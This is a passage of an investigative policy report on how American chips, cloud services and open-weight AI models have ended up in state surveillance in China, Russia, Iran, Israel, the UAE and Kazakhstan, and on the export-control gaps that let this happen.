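American chips reached police cameras through Chinese surveillance companies. Nvidia and Intel's partnerships with the three biggest put AI into cameras across China, including in Xinjiang and Tibet, until US sanctions ended the partnerships. Smaller firms kept their access for longer. According to the Associated Press, Nvidia wrote on WeChat in 2022 that two Chinese surveillance companies, Watrix and GEOAI, had used its chips to train patrol drones and software that identifies people by their walk. Identifying people this way, called gait recognition, relies on measuring how a person's outline changes from one picture to the next, so it can work when the face is covered or too far away to recognize.

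Nvidia said that these relationships have ended, and that it makes no surveillance systems or software and does not work with police in China. That may be accurate, but it leaves out what Nvidia's customers do with its chips. Nvidia publicised a gait-recognition firm's use of them, so it knew what that firm made. In an older post, from 2013 or later, Nvidia said that a Chinese police institute was using its chips for surveillance research. It did not address that history when reporters asked.

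At least eight Chinese police projects had procurement documents that required both Intel and NVIDIA chips to run software that detects Uyghurs, according to IPVM's *China Uyghur Analytic Projects Require Intel And NVIDIA, Intel Condemns, NVIDIA Silent*. The software sorts faces into ethnic categories, so an operator can search for everyone in one category without knowing who they are. Intel condemned this use and said that it had not known about it and did not always control where its chips ended up. The requirements show that the people designing these systems expected to be able to get the chips, but they don't prove that the chips were delivered.

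### The Urumqi computing centre

The clearest case of American chips in a surveillance data centre is the Urumqi Cloud Computing Center, in the capital of Xinjiang. It had run on Intel and Nvidia chips since it opened in 2016, according to a New York Times report by Paul Mozur and Don Clark, reposted in *How China's Intrusive Surveillance Runs On US AI Technology* (Low, 2020). The chip makers sold to Sugon, the Chinese computer company behind the centre. Sugon was an important supplier to China's military and security forces, but it also made computers for ordinary businesses.

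By 2018, according to company disclosures, the centre could connect to 10,000 video feeds and analyse 1,000 of them at once. One of the most powerful computers in the region could therefore analyse only a tenth of its feeds at any moment. Even so, 1,000 feeds produce 24,000 hours of footage a day, which would take one person nearly three years to watch without sleeping. Local officials said in 2017 that the centre would support Sharp Eyes, a police surveillance project, and could search 100 million photographs in a second. That speed is believable, because at 512 numbers per face the search takes about 100 billion operations, which a few server chips could manage. These figures come from officials and from a company with something to sell, so the real performance may have been lower.

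Sugon kept upgrading the machine. It ranked 221st among the world's fastest computers in 2018 and 135th in November 2019, when it had Intel Xeon Gold 5118 processors and Nvidia Tesla V100 chips. Two security-force data centres were next door, and six prisons and re-education centres were nearby. In 2018 Sugon boasted that the computers had moved police from tracking people afterwards to "before-the-fact predictive policing". It later told the Times that the complex had been meant for tracking licence plates and other city management, and that these systems had worked badly and been replaced by other uses. However, official media still described the complex as a centre for processing video in September 2020.

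Mozur and Clark found no evidence that the sales broke any law, since they predated the American restrictions. Both chip makers said they were unaware of any misuse. But Nvidia evidently knew that the customer was watching people on a large scale, because it praised the centre's "high capacity video surveillance application" in marketing material from about 2015. Nvidia said that video surveillance was then a normal part of the discussion about smart cities. That defence is fair for 2015, when few outsiders knew how far the abuses in Xinjiang would go, but much less persuasive for the chips that arrived by 2019, when governments around the world were protesting.

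In December 2020, more than four years after the centre opened, the chairs of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China wrote to both chief executives. In the letter to Nvidia, published in the commission's *Xinjiang* (2020), they asked whether the company had known about its customers' police work, what checks it had made, and how many export licences it had sought for buyers on the Entity List.

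### Moscow's metro

In Russia, where the chip makers have left the market altogether, police have used facial recognition to stop people on their way to protests. In spring 2022, Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee, stood alone in Moscow with a poster that read "Peace to Ukraine". A little over a week later, police stopped him as he entered a metro station on his way to a protest and told him the facial recognition system had flagged him. Cameras photograph passengers at the gates, an algorithm compares the pictures with a database, and police arrive within seconds or minutes, according to *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent*, Masri's March 2023 investigation for Reuters. A Russian monitoring group counted at least 141 such preventive detentions in 2022. Masri also reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that the cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds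 of protesters, most of them in 2021.

State contracts show that Moscow used recognition software from three Russian firms, NtechLab, VisionLabs and Tevian, and from Synesis of Belarus. NtechLab and VisionLabs had used Nvidia chips, and Synesis had used Intel processors to improve a platform "for law enforcement". A VisionLabs executive called Nvidia's chips the "industry standard" for training face-recognition systems. American agencies had also given the companies minor help. All four took part in accuracy tests run by the US standards institute, and NtechLab won $40,000 in contests funded by an arm of American intelligence. The agencies said that neither was an endorsement.

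Nvidia and Intel stopped shipping to Russia in March 2022, after the United States tightened its export rules. But customs records show at least 129 shipments of Nvidia products reaching Russia through third parties between April and October of that year. At least 57 of those shipments contained graphics processors. Intel products worth at least $457 million arrived in the same seven months. Masri did not trace any of these goods to the cameras, and many of them probably went to offices, shops or the army.

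NtechLab's chief executive said in October 2023 that its system was operating in 60 Russian regions, up from five in 2021, the investigative outlet VSquare reported. This is the company's own claim, and "operating" might mean a handful of cameras in some places. Even so, expansion on this scale is hard to reconcile with a serious chip shortage. The system may have run on hardware that customers bought before the war or on parts that came through third countries.

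The European Union sanctioned NtechLab and Tevian in July 2023 over the use of their face recognition in human rights violations, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Online gig work is feeding Russia's surveillance machine* (2024). Leaked documents that the Bureau examined describe a three-year surveillance project with a budget of about 11 billion roubles, including 83 million a year for NtechLab's software. Over three years, the software comes to a little over 2% of the budget. The Russian state could pay much more for recognition software, or for the chips to run it, without adding much to the project's cost.

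### Tiandy and Iran

American chips reportedly reached the security services of Iran, a country under much older sanctions, through Tiandy, a Chinese maker of video equipment. Tiandy used Intel processors in its network video recorders, which digitise and store footage from a set of cameras. Some of these recorders went to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, according to FDD (2022), an American think tank that was campaigning for the US to blacklist the company. The think tank also accused Tiandy of making "tiger chairs", in which Chinese police immobilise and torture detainees.

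The US government added Tiandy to its Entity List two weeks later. BIS's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022) says that one company, which it doesn't name, was involved in high-tech surveillance of Uyghurs and enabled the Revolutionary Guard to obtain American goods. Biometric Update's *US blacklists Tiandy Technologies as Intel washes its hands* identified the company as Tiandy. Intel, which had listed Tiandy as a partner, had already removed those references from its website. It told NBC News that it had stopped doing business with Tiandy "following an internal review", according to Iran International's *US Sanctions Chinese Video Surveillance Firm Supplying Iran*.

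This could happen without Intel selling anything to Iran, because its part went into a Chinese product as a small component. A check on Intel's direct customer would have helped only if it had also covered that customer's buyers. Tiandy's involvement with Iran was discoverable, since a think tank found it, but the review that ended Intel's relationship with Tiandy appears to have come only when outsiders were already looking into the company.

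### Why the police-equipment ban missed chips

The ban that the United States imposed after the Tiananmen killings covered "crime control and detection" equipment, and it largely ended sales to China of restraints, helmets, shields and batons. The control applies to listed types of goods. Officials can list handcuffs without disrupting other trade because handcuffs have one obvious purpose, but processors have thousands of uses and appear on no such list, even when the buyer is a police bureau.

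American regulators broadly allowed technology companies to sell servers, routers and eventually AI surveillance systems to Chinese police, while warning sex shops about shipping novelty gold handcuffs to China, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. Government Helped U.S. Firms Sell Tech Used for Surveillance in China*, published in October 2025. The export ban explicitly covered fingerprint recognition systems, but companies could still sell equipment that processed, stored and compared fingerprints, so a police force could buy most of a system in pieces.

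Members of Congress introduced bills to close the gap in 2006, 2007, 2009, 2011 and 2013, and all failed. In 2008 the Commerce Department asked for comments on controlling biometric devices and integrated security systems, but a new administration took over before the department had finished. Most of its attempts to tighten the rules on surveillance products in 2014 and 2015 also failed.

Companies lobbied heavily against these measures. Reporters found that technology and telecoms companies had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over two decades on lobbyists who worked on China trade bills, among other subjects. But officials who tried to write such rules also faced the difficulty that the technology had mostly harmless uses. Kevin Wolf, an assistant secretary at Commerce who began drafting a surveillance rule in 2016, said that "99 percent of all of those applications are perfectly benign".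 Wolf thought a ban on cameras that can recognize faces would have severely disrupted international trade. Eric Hirschhorn, who was Wolf's superior at the time as head of BIS, asked whether the United States should refuse to sell China computers because one in 10,000 might hold data about a dissident.

Both are good arguments against banning a type of product, but they are much weaker against banning sales to a type of buyer. Hirschhorn's one computer in 10,000 is hard to find when the buyer is unknown, but the odds are very different when the order comes from the public security bureau of a prefecture in Xinjiang, and the seller knows who the buyer is.

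### How Washington promoted the sales

The US Commerce Department restricted exports of police equipment, but it also helped companies find police customers. Its export-promotion arm, the US Commercial Service, spent more than a decade introducing American vendors to Chinese security agencies and officials, according to archived government webpages cited by the Associated Press. It invited firms to a Chinese security exhibition in 2004 and steadily promoted police trade shows under Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama. In 2007 the department ran a webinar, at $35 per person, on how to enter the Chinese security market and sell surveillance tools to the public sector. Jeanette Chu, who helped present it, recalled asking herself about "the scary potential of each item".

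In 2010 the State Department's human rights report criticised police surveillance of Chinese activists. That year the American ambassador led a trade mission to Xinjiang, where the authorities had arrested thousands of Uyghurs after the riots of 2009, and the US Commercial Service advertised opportunities to sell the central government a city-wide surveillance system. Under a draft plan from 2015, the United States and China would do joint research on "urban security" with companies such as IBM.

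This history weakens the government's position more than the companies'. In 2010, export law mostly allowed chip companies to supply Chinese camera makers, and the Commerce Department was encouraging more of these sales. That promotion later faded, and after the sanctions of 2019 and 2020, the department stopped referring to work with Chinese police in its annual reports for American industry.

### The 2024 proposal and the European rule

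In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to restrict exports of face-recognition systems and to stop many more foreign military, police and intelligence bodies from receiving American goods. The draft called police and similar agencies "foreign-security end users." A rule based on the buyer would have avoided much of Wolf's difficulty, because exporters would have had to check who was buying instead of guessing what an ordinary part might do.

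The US Chamber of Commerce objected that the proposed rule would slow business considerably and lose companies customers who posed no threat to security or human rights. The rule stalled. The Chamber was right that it would have been a burden, since every exporter would have had to screen for police agencies, which often buy through contractors with unremarkable names. But exporters who already knew they were selling to a police force would have had little extra work, and the law still requires nothing of them unless the item or the buyer is on a list.

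The European Union had taken a different approach in its 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or security uses. As adopted, the regulation lets national authorities require a licence for cyber-surveillance items that are not on a control list if they may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. Exporters must report such a purpose if their own checks reveal it. Because the rule depends on how an item will be used, it more closely matches the way general-purpose parts cause harm.

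However, the regulation defines cyber-surveillance items narrowly, as those "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" by extracting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. That definition fits spyware and phone-interception equipment. But an Intel processor is not specially designed for surveillance, and a camera in plain view above a metro gate is not covert. A European company selling general-purpose chips to a police contractor would therefore probably fall outside the rule, even if everyone involved knew what the system was for.

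### The Entity List from October 2019

*U.S. Tech Companies Prop Up China's Vast Surveillance Network* recounted that in October 2019 the Trump administration put eight Chinese surveillance companies on the Entity List for their part in repression in Xinjiang. They included Hikvision and Dahua, the two largest camera makers, and SenseTime, which develops face recognition. The government also listed police bureaus in Xinjiang. By December 2020 it had listed 48 Chinese companies and government bodies over abuses there.

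Listing filled the gap in the Tiananmen ban for these buyers. A supplier could need a licence to send a listed camera maker even an ordinary processor or hard drive that other Chinese customers could buy freely. But the restriction only covers what a listed company receives from the United States, so Hikvision could still sell its products to any police force in China if it could get the parts.

Listing a company also does not automatically list its subsidiaries, which are separate legal persons and may number in the dozens. BIS tried to fix this with its Affiliates Rule, published on 30 September 2025, which extends the restrictions to any company that listed entities own by 50% or more. If one listed firm owned 30% of a camera factory and another owned 25%, the factory would be covered even though it was not listed itself. The exporter would have to work this out from ownership records,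 which can be hard to obtain in China.

BIS suspended the rule that November for a year. It later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats the extension as part of the trade truce between the two countries. China made a matching concession by suspending its own export controls on 16 American entities for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). A human rights listing can therefore lose much of its reach for reasons unrelated to human rights. As of December 2026, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed surveillance firm is again outside the automatic restriction.

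Even if the rule were in force, it would miss some important companies, such as China Telecom Xinjiang. That company runs at least four data centres in the region and has contracts with the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation that runs cities, farms and companies and is under American sanctions. China Telecom, the subsidiary's parent, is on a Treasury list that stops Americans trading its shares, but *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026) points out that it is not on the Entity List. The subsidiary would therefore inherit no restriction from it.

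### What changed after the listings

The listings ended some relationships. Nvidia and Intel stopped working with the largest camera makers, and Intel said it no longer sold chips to Sugon for supercomputers. This was a real loss for the camera makers, because joint engineering is the help a sanctioned company finds hardest to replace through a distributor. Sugon's loss was partial, since Intel was still selling it lower-end chips in late 2020.

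Export bans disrupted police purchases less. In April 2020 the public security bureau of Kizilsu, a prefecture in Xinjiang, bought a computing platform with Intel-based servers, although the American government had blacklisted the bureau the year before. The Times report that Low reposted does not establish who supplied the chips or whether anyone broke the rules. Police in two Xinjiang counties, Yanqi and Qitai, had bought surveillance systems with lower-level Intel chips in 2019. Buyers could go through resellers in other countries, or buy chips that American companies made overseas.

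The listings did not ruin the companies either. Hikvision's annual revenue rose 60%, from about 57.7 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92.5 billion in 2024, so it evidently found enough chips to keep growing. SenseTime's revenue rose from about 3 billion yuan in 2019 to a peak of 4.7 billion in 2021, then fell to about 3.8 billion in 2024. It is hard to tell from these totals how fast either company would have grown without sanctions, because the pandemic and the debts of Chinese local governments also hurt their sales in these years, and SenseTime moved much of its business into other kinds of AI.

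Some of those chips would have had to be Chinese. In September 2020, Brookings still judged that China lacked viable alternatives to the chips and storage Western companies were selling it. Around that time, Maya Wang, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, feared that China would learn to make its own within a few years and that outsiders would then have no way to stop the abuses. Government documents from Xinjiang in 2024 and 2025 show a growing preference for domestic suppliers such as Huawei and Inspur, and some projects required Chinese products, including an operating system to replace Windows. Sanctions probably hastened this shift, though Beijing had been pursuing technological self-sufficiency since at least 2013.

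Foreign chips have not been fully replaced. In September 2025, Kang reported that procurement records showed Nvidia and Intel chips were still "critical" for Chinese policing systems. Kondi reached a similar conclusion for Xinjiang after searching about 420,000 government-approved projects for mentions of data centres. Intel processors appeared across the data-centre projects, and some of the projects required compatibility with Nvidia or AMD products. Kondi suggested that new systems may need to work with older Western equipment, and that Chinese buyers may hope export controls will be loosened or expect to get around them. For ordinary processors, compatibility with older equipment seems the most likely reason, because export controls do not cover them.

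Surveillance purchases can include ordinary consumer chips. In October 2024 a vocational school in Yanqi, which the Construction Corps operates, ordered a "smart campus" system for 796,900 yuan (about $113,000). It included 15 Hikvision face-recognition terminals, five for the cafeteria and ten for building entrances. Each terminal could store 50,000 faces and identify someone in under 0.2 seconds, and the system would send an alert with a photograph when a student broke a curfew. The order also included ten desktop computers with Intel Core i5 processors and Nvidia GeForce RTX 4060 Ti graphics cards, which are made for gaming.

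Kondi wrote that these desktops handle the face-recognition processing. That may overstate their role, since the terminals have their own databases and seem able to do the matching themselves. The site is a school rather than a police station, although vocational schools in the region have been criticised as places of indoctrination and detention. The contract does show that a Hikvision system was on order for Xinjiang five years after the company's listing, along with American chips that no performance limit covered. As Morrison Foerster described it, the November 2026 rule on remote access concerns advanced computing chips in data centres, so it would not change that.

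C4ADS (2026), the research group that published Kondi's report, wants the US government to put China Telecom and its provincial subsidiaries on the Entity List. It also recommends mandatory checks after delivery on dual-use technology bound for regions with records of atrocities. Such checks can work when the host government allows them. In December 2022, BIS took 25 Chinese parties off its restricted lists after completing inspections with Beijing's cooperation, and added nine Russian parties to the Entity List because it could not complete their inspections. Checks are practical for a few large data centres with known owners. They are harder to apply to ten gaming computers that a local contractor could buy from a shop, because an inspector would first have to learn of the sale.

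## What have cloud companies hosted for state surveillance?

Cloud companies seem far better placed than chip makers to notice a surveillance agency and refuse to serve it, though this depends on what their records show and whether anyone reads them. A cloud company keeps the hardware in its own building, measures what each customer uses and can switch the service off, while a shop that sells a graphics card seldom hears about it again.

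### What a host can see

A customer that wants to store and transcribe recorded phone calls opens a cloud account with a name, an email address and a means of payment. It then chooses a region, which is the group of data centres that will hold its files, and services such as storage, rented processors or a ready-made speech-recognition model. The provider meters each service to bill for it, so its records show who pays, where the customer logs in from, where the data is, how much there is and which services process it. These records can reveal a lot about what the customer is doing, since few customers store thousands of terabytes and also pay for machine translation.

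The provider knows much less about the content. Cloud companies normally encrypt stored files, scrambling them so that only someone with the key can read them. If the provider holds the key, it could open the files, but its contracts usually forbid this except in narrow circumstances. If the customer encrypts the files before uploading them and keeps the key, the provider cannot read them. A speech-recognition service has to receive unencrypted audio, but no employee has to listen to it. So providers don't know what they host partly because they cannot read some of it and partly because they have promised not to look, a promise that hospitals and dissidents also rely on.

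Cloud companies meter usage to bill customers, but this does not show what the data is for. A million hours of speech could come from a bank's call centre or from wiretaps, and the bill would look much the same.

A provider may still learn the purpose from its dealings with the customer. Someone who opens an account on a website may never speak to an employee, but a government negotiating a large contract meets salespeople, lawyers and engineers, so the company's emails may contain more evidence of the purpose than its usage meters. If a local partner runs the data centre or resells the service, the partner has those conversations, and the foreign company learns only what the partner passes on. Customers can also run cloud companies' software on their own servers, where the company may not meter their use. In a statement about its work for Israel, Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it cannot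 see how customers use its software on their own machines, or what the Israeli defence ministry does on other companies' clouds.

### Landasoft's self-service accounts

Landasoft, the Shanghai company behind Xinjiang's policing platform, opened accounts with Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure during the mass detentions there. The police would have been Landasoft's customers, so Amazon and Microsoft might have known Landasoft only as a Chinese software firm with a small bill.

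AWS told Kang that Landasoft had used its services little and only briefly, which it could establish from its usage records. AWS also denied that the services had any part in the Xinjiang crackdown, which is harder to prove because it depends on what Landasoft used them for. The low usage supports the denial, because a platform with files on most of Xinjiang's roughly 25 million people would have needed large amounts of storage and processing around the clock. But a small, short-lived account would have been enough to test a police product or demonstrate it to a buyer.

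Microsoft retired the self-service portal in 2021 and said that any Landasoft data was deleted. Providers normally delete a former customer's files, and keeping them would create its own privacy problem, but the deletion means nobody can now check what Landasoft stored. Landasoft's leaked emails are good evidence that it wanted to sell cloud products to police, but they do not show that police data ever reached either cloud.

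Closing the accounts would probably have made little difference in Xinjiang. Landasoft also bought software from Pivotal, an American company whose products let customers run cloud applications on servers of their choice. It could have rented from a Chinese provider such as Huawei.

### Unit 8200's archive of phone calls

The Israeli army's use of Azure is the best-documented case of a cloud company discovering mass surveillance on its servers and refusing to keep hosting it. Israel is usually classed as a democracy, although most of the Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza, whose calls the army recorded, cannot vote in its elections.

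Unit 8200 intercepts communications for the Israeli army. It used to store the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects, but its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to record everyone, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. The investigation, published in August 2025 with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. In late 2021, Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won support for a separate, customised area within Azure. Engineers from both organisations were soon in daily contact. Several sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour".

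The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The 11,500 terabytes are equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio, but they include data from other army units. A later Guardian report, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, put the intercepted calls at up to 8,000 terabytes. At the same conversion rate, that would be about 140 million hours.

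Sources told +972 Magazine that the army's own servers could not hold the whole archive, but an army could buy enough storage to do so. A single data-centre hard drive can store 20 terabytes, so 400 would hold the archive and 1,200 would hold it with two spare copies. One person familiar with the project said that moving the data to Microsoft cost significantly more than buying servers and processors would have. Azure probably let the unit expand faster than it could have by building its own data centre, but the unit could have bought what Azure provided elsewhere.

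Three intelligence sources said officers had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, and that it often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, the archive was "where they find the excuse". Others said it had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. Because the archive holds everyone's calls, officers can use it both to uncover attacks and to find remarks to use against anyone else.

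Microsoft and the journalists' sources disagreed about what the company knew. Microsoft said that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting, and that it had been unaware of any surveillance of civilians. The leaked documents give this account some support because they do not appear to state the project's ultimate goal. But they record the unit's plan to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. An intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had heard that the unit was running out of space for audio files, and that this made the purpose "pretty clear".

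### How Microsoft found out and what it withdrew

In May 2025, Microsoft reported the results of its first review of the Israeli military's use of its products. It said that interviews with dozens of employees and a review of documents had produced no evidence that the products had been used to harm people in Gaza or that the military had breached Microsoft's terms of service. After the August investigation, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a second review.

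On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some services to a unit of the defence ministry, including specific cloud storage and AI services. He said the reviewers had read financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but had not opened any of the ministry's files. Microsoft's own records showed that the ministry was using storage in the Netherlands and AI services, and this supported parts of the Guardian's reporting. The records also made it hard to believe the Israeli army's statement, made after +972 Magazine published its article, that Microsoft was not helping it to store or process data and never had.

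Microsoft presumably had many of the same billing records in May, but by August its reviewers also had a precise allegation, so they knew to look for call recordings in a particular country. Smith thanked the Guardian and said that some of its sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. A cloud company that will not read its customers' files can use its own records to confirm a suspicion, but it may need someone else to raise that suspicion first.

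The unit appears to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands before Microsoft acted. The move came in early August, within days of the investigation's publication and about seven weeks before Smith's announcement. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to use AWS instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions. If the unit did so, Microsoft's refusal forced it to change suppliers and move the archive, but the unit still has the calls.

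In 2022, before the unit had any trouble with Microsoft, Israel's justice ministry warned that French and German laws requiring companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations might lead to orders restricting services to Israel. It also warned that the Netherlands was preparing similar legislation. The location of the data could therefore matter as well as the host's own policy. The reporting does not establish whether this concern prompted the quick removal.

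Covington finished its work after the September announcement without changing its factual findings. Microsoft then promised several reforms in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. It is strengthening its reviews before signing contracts related to national security, and employees can now report concerns about how customers use its technology, anonymously if they wish. It is also re-examining how it manages security clearances in some countries. This may be the most useful change, because an employee with a foreign government's clearance may not be free to tell headquarters what a military customer is doing. Microsoft did not say whether that had happened with Unit 8200, and its summary does not make clear what its Israeli staff knew.

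Microsoft still provides the ministry with software, professional services, Azure storage and computing, and AI services that include translation. In October 2025, Access Now and several other rights groups published a letter they had earlier sent privately to the company. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) urged Microsoft to avoid contributing to further abuses. Outsiders would find it difficult to judge a partial withdrawal because they cannot see which subscriptions Microsoft closed or what the remaining ones do.

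### Microsoft's agreement with G42

Microsoft is both a cloud provider and an investor in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a closed autocracy on V-Dem's scale. The country's national security adviser oversees G42, an AI group based in Abu Dhabi, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). In April 2024, Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Microsoft (2024) announced that G42 would move its data platform and other essential infrastructure to Azure.

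Officials in Washington were mainly concerned about China. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman, asked the Commerce Department to investigate whether G42 posed export-control risks, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft's Partnership With Middle East AI Firm Under Scrutiny*. G42 reportedly agreed to remove Huawei hardware from its AI infrastructure as part of the Microsoft deal. G42 had already reached an understanding with the Commerce Department in 2023 to scale back its presence in China, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024), which cited other outlets' reporting.

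Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the binding agreement is between the two companies, which drew it up in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft (2025) later said that the agreement commits both companies to meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer, data protection and responsible AI. It also covers know-your-customer checks, which establish who a buyer is.

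Microsoft's two announcements list these subjects without giving the clauses, and do not show whether a police force that passes an identity check could still be refused because of what it plans to do. An identity check is most useful against a disguised buyer, such as a Chinese company behind an Emirati front. It does little when the buyer is openly the state. G42 might also find it awkward to question a security agency on Microsoft's behalf, because the national security adviser oversees G42.

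Microsoft's standard terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and Smith said the company applies this principle in every country. Emirati agencies that use Azure are therefore bound by it on paper. But Unit 8200 was bound by Microsoft's terms too, and the company acted only after journalists described the archive.

Microsoft installed chips equivalent to 21,500 Nvidia A100 processors in its own data centres in the United Arab Emirates, under licences from the Biden administration. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400. Microsoft said it uses the chips to offer its own models and those of OpenAI, Anthropic and open-source developers. It also said it works with G42 to serve public and private organisations, but it named no police customer.

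G42's subsidiary Core42 sells government agencies a version of Azure that includes its own control software, Insight. The Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement has made this cloud part of a 13 billion dirham ($3.54 billion) plan to automate all government processes. According to a Microsoft document, Insight applies Emirati regulations and continuously monitors whether customers comply with them. This monitoring will not flag surveillance that Emirati law permits. Microsoft's terms might still forbid such surveillance, but how much Microsoft learns about each agency depends on its arrangements with Core42.

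The two companies may also swap roles. Bloomberg, citing Smith, reported that Microsoft could later host some of its applications in G42's data centres to reach customers in Africa and Central Asia, according to EnterpriseAM. G42 would then control the buildings and machines, and Microsoft would supply the service running on them.

### Presight's police software

G42's subsidiary Presight sells police a fusion platform called the AI-Policing Suite, which combines records from many sources, maps the relationships between people, assigns risk scores and sends alerts. Presight advertises more than 150 AI models for identifying suspects and predicting where crimes will occur, and a "Detective Assistant" that proposes hypotheses and ranks leads. The relationship maps do much the same job as IBM's i2, and the Xinjiang platform also had risk scores and alerts. The software could support a campaign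 to detain people for their religion or ethnicity if a government supplied the data and the criteria, but these similarities do not mean that Presight's customers use it that way.

Presight has a cooperation agreement with Abu Dhabi Police and also sells abroad. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42's Presight finds new markets* (2025) listed government contracts in Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan and Albania, among other places. Presight reported that its revenue from outside the UAE more than doubled in 2025 to 1.17 billion dirhams, 38.5% of the total. Not all of this revenue comes from policing. For example, one of its ventures in Azerbaijan has a preliminary agreement with the state oil company.

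Presight offers the policing suite on a national cloud or on a customer's own premises, and its product page lists no supplier of chips, cloud services or models. When Presight reported its 2024 results, it described Microsoft, Dell and Intel as technology partners but did not link them to police software. Presight (2025) announced that its first product on Microsoft's online marketplace for Azure was NewsPulse, a tool that analyses news and drafts reports. These announcements show that Microsoft and Presight do business together, but not that the policing suite runs on Azure. If a police force installed the suite on its own servers, Microsoft probably could not see how the police used it.

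### Whose chips run Astana's system?

Presight has a six-year, $190 million contract with Astana, the capital of Kazakhstan, which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy. The plan is to feed the city's existing video sources into a digital twin, a computer model of the city updated with new data, according to Channel Post MEA's *Presight Partners with City of Astana for AI-Powered Smart City Project*. Presight (2026) reported that by April 2026 the platform was combining data from transport, infrastructure and public safety systems. The project is also meant to expand AI-powered monitoring and to complete the digital twin by 2030, according to Kemelova (2026), in *Kazakhstan's Smart City Strategy Enters New Phase Through Global AI Partnerships*. The stated aims include easing traffic and speeding up emergency services, and the system could well do both.

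Presight also helped design Alem.Cloud, Kazakhstan's national supercomputer, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan entered the TOP 100 supercomputers in the world*. The machine has 496 Nvidia H200 chips and Intel processors in Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers, according to *National Supercomputer* by the state company National Information Technologies. The company says the machine is for start-ups, universities, researchers and businesses, and for analysing anonymised data from government and commercial organisations, and does not list policing as a use.

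The camera project in Astana and this supercomputer had separate contracts. Astana Hub, a technology park, recorded one agreement for the Nvidia machines and another for a data centre to support the smart city. The smart city data centre was under construction in July 2025, according to Presight, which presented it to Kazakhstan's president in April 2026 as a "sovereign" facility built for the city's systems. These announcements do not identify its chips or the models that analyse the video. It plausibly uses Nvidia chips, which are common in video analysis, and no public information rules out a network link to Alem.Cloud. Kazakh companies are responsible for 60% of the smart city project, so some parts may have come through local contractors.

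There is some evidence of political surveillance in Kazakhstan. The activist Boqaev told RFE/RL that a police database contains his photograph and labels him a "civil activist", and that the interior ministry's anti-extremism department made the entry. The authorities deny that the entry refers to him. In what seems to be the same case, the Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights* newsletter says that police stopped a blogger after facial recognition identified him. The newsletter warns that Presight's project will give the government infrastructure that can watch dissidents. This concern is reasonable because the system joins video with public safety data, but neither account establishes that Presight's software held or used the activist's record.

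The Human Rights Foundation raised a similar concern about Saudi Arabia, where the state-linked company HUMAIN has partnered with Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. The companies say Saudi organisations will be able to use AI while keeping control of their data, models and computing. This could protect a Saudi hospital's records from a foreign company, but it could also leave Mistral unable to tell whether a security agency was using its models, because it would not have even the storage and billing records that Microsoft had for Unit 8200.

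## How are police and armed forces using open-weight models?

When a police force runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the developer has no bills or usage records, so it knows even less about its use than Microsoft knew about Unit 8200. Outsiders depend on what users reveal in purchase notices, official announcements and research papers, and occasionally by mistake. Nearly all of this evidence concerns China, and most of the models now come from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen.

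### From a download to a working tool

A provincial police force that wants a model to answer detectives' questions about old cases must first choose one small enough for its servers. The model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes, which two data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each can hold. Engineers can round each weight to half a byte, which cuts the total to 35 gigabytes but makes the answers somewhat worse. With the same rounding, a model with seven billion weights needs 3.5 gigabytes and would run on the gaming cards that the vocational school in Yanqi ordered.

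A county police bureau that announces it has installed "DeepSeek" may be running something far weaker than R1, DeepSeek's best-known model. R1 has 671 billion weights, which do not fit on a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips even at one byte each. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also published much smaller models, made by training versions of the open-weight models Qwen and Llama on R1's answers. Llama comes from the American company Meta, so the bureau may even be using a model that Meta mostly built.

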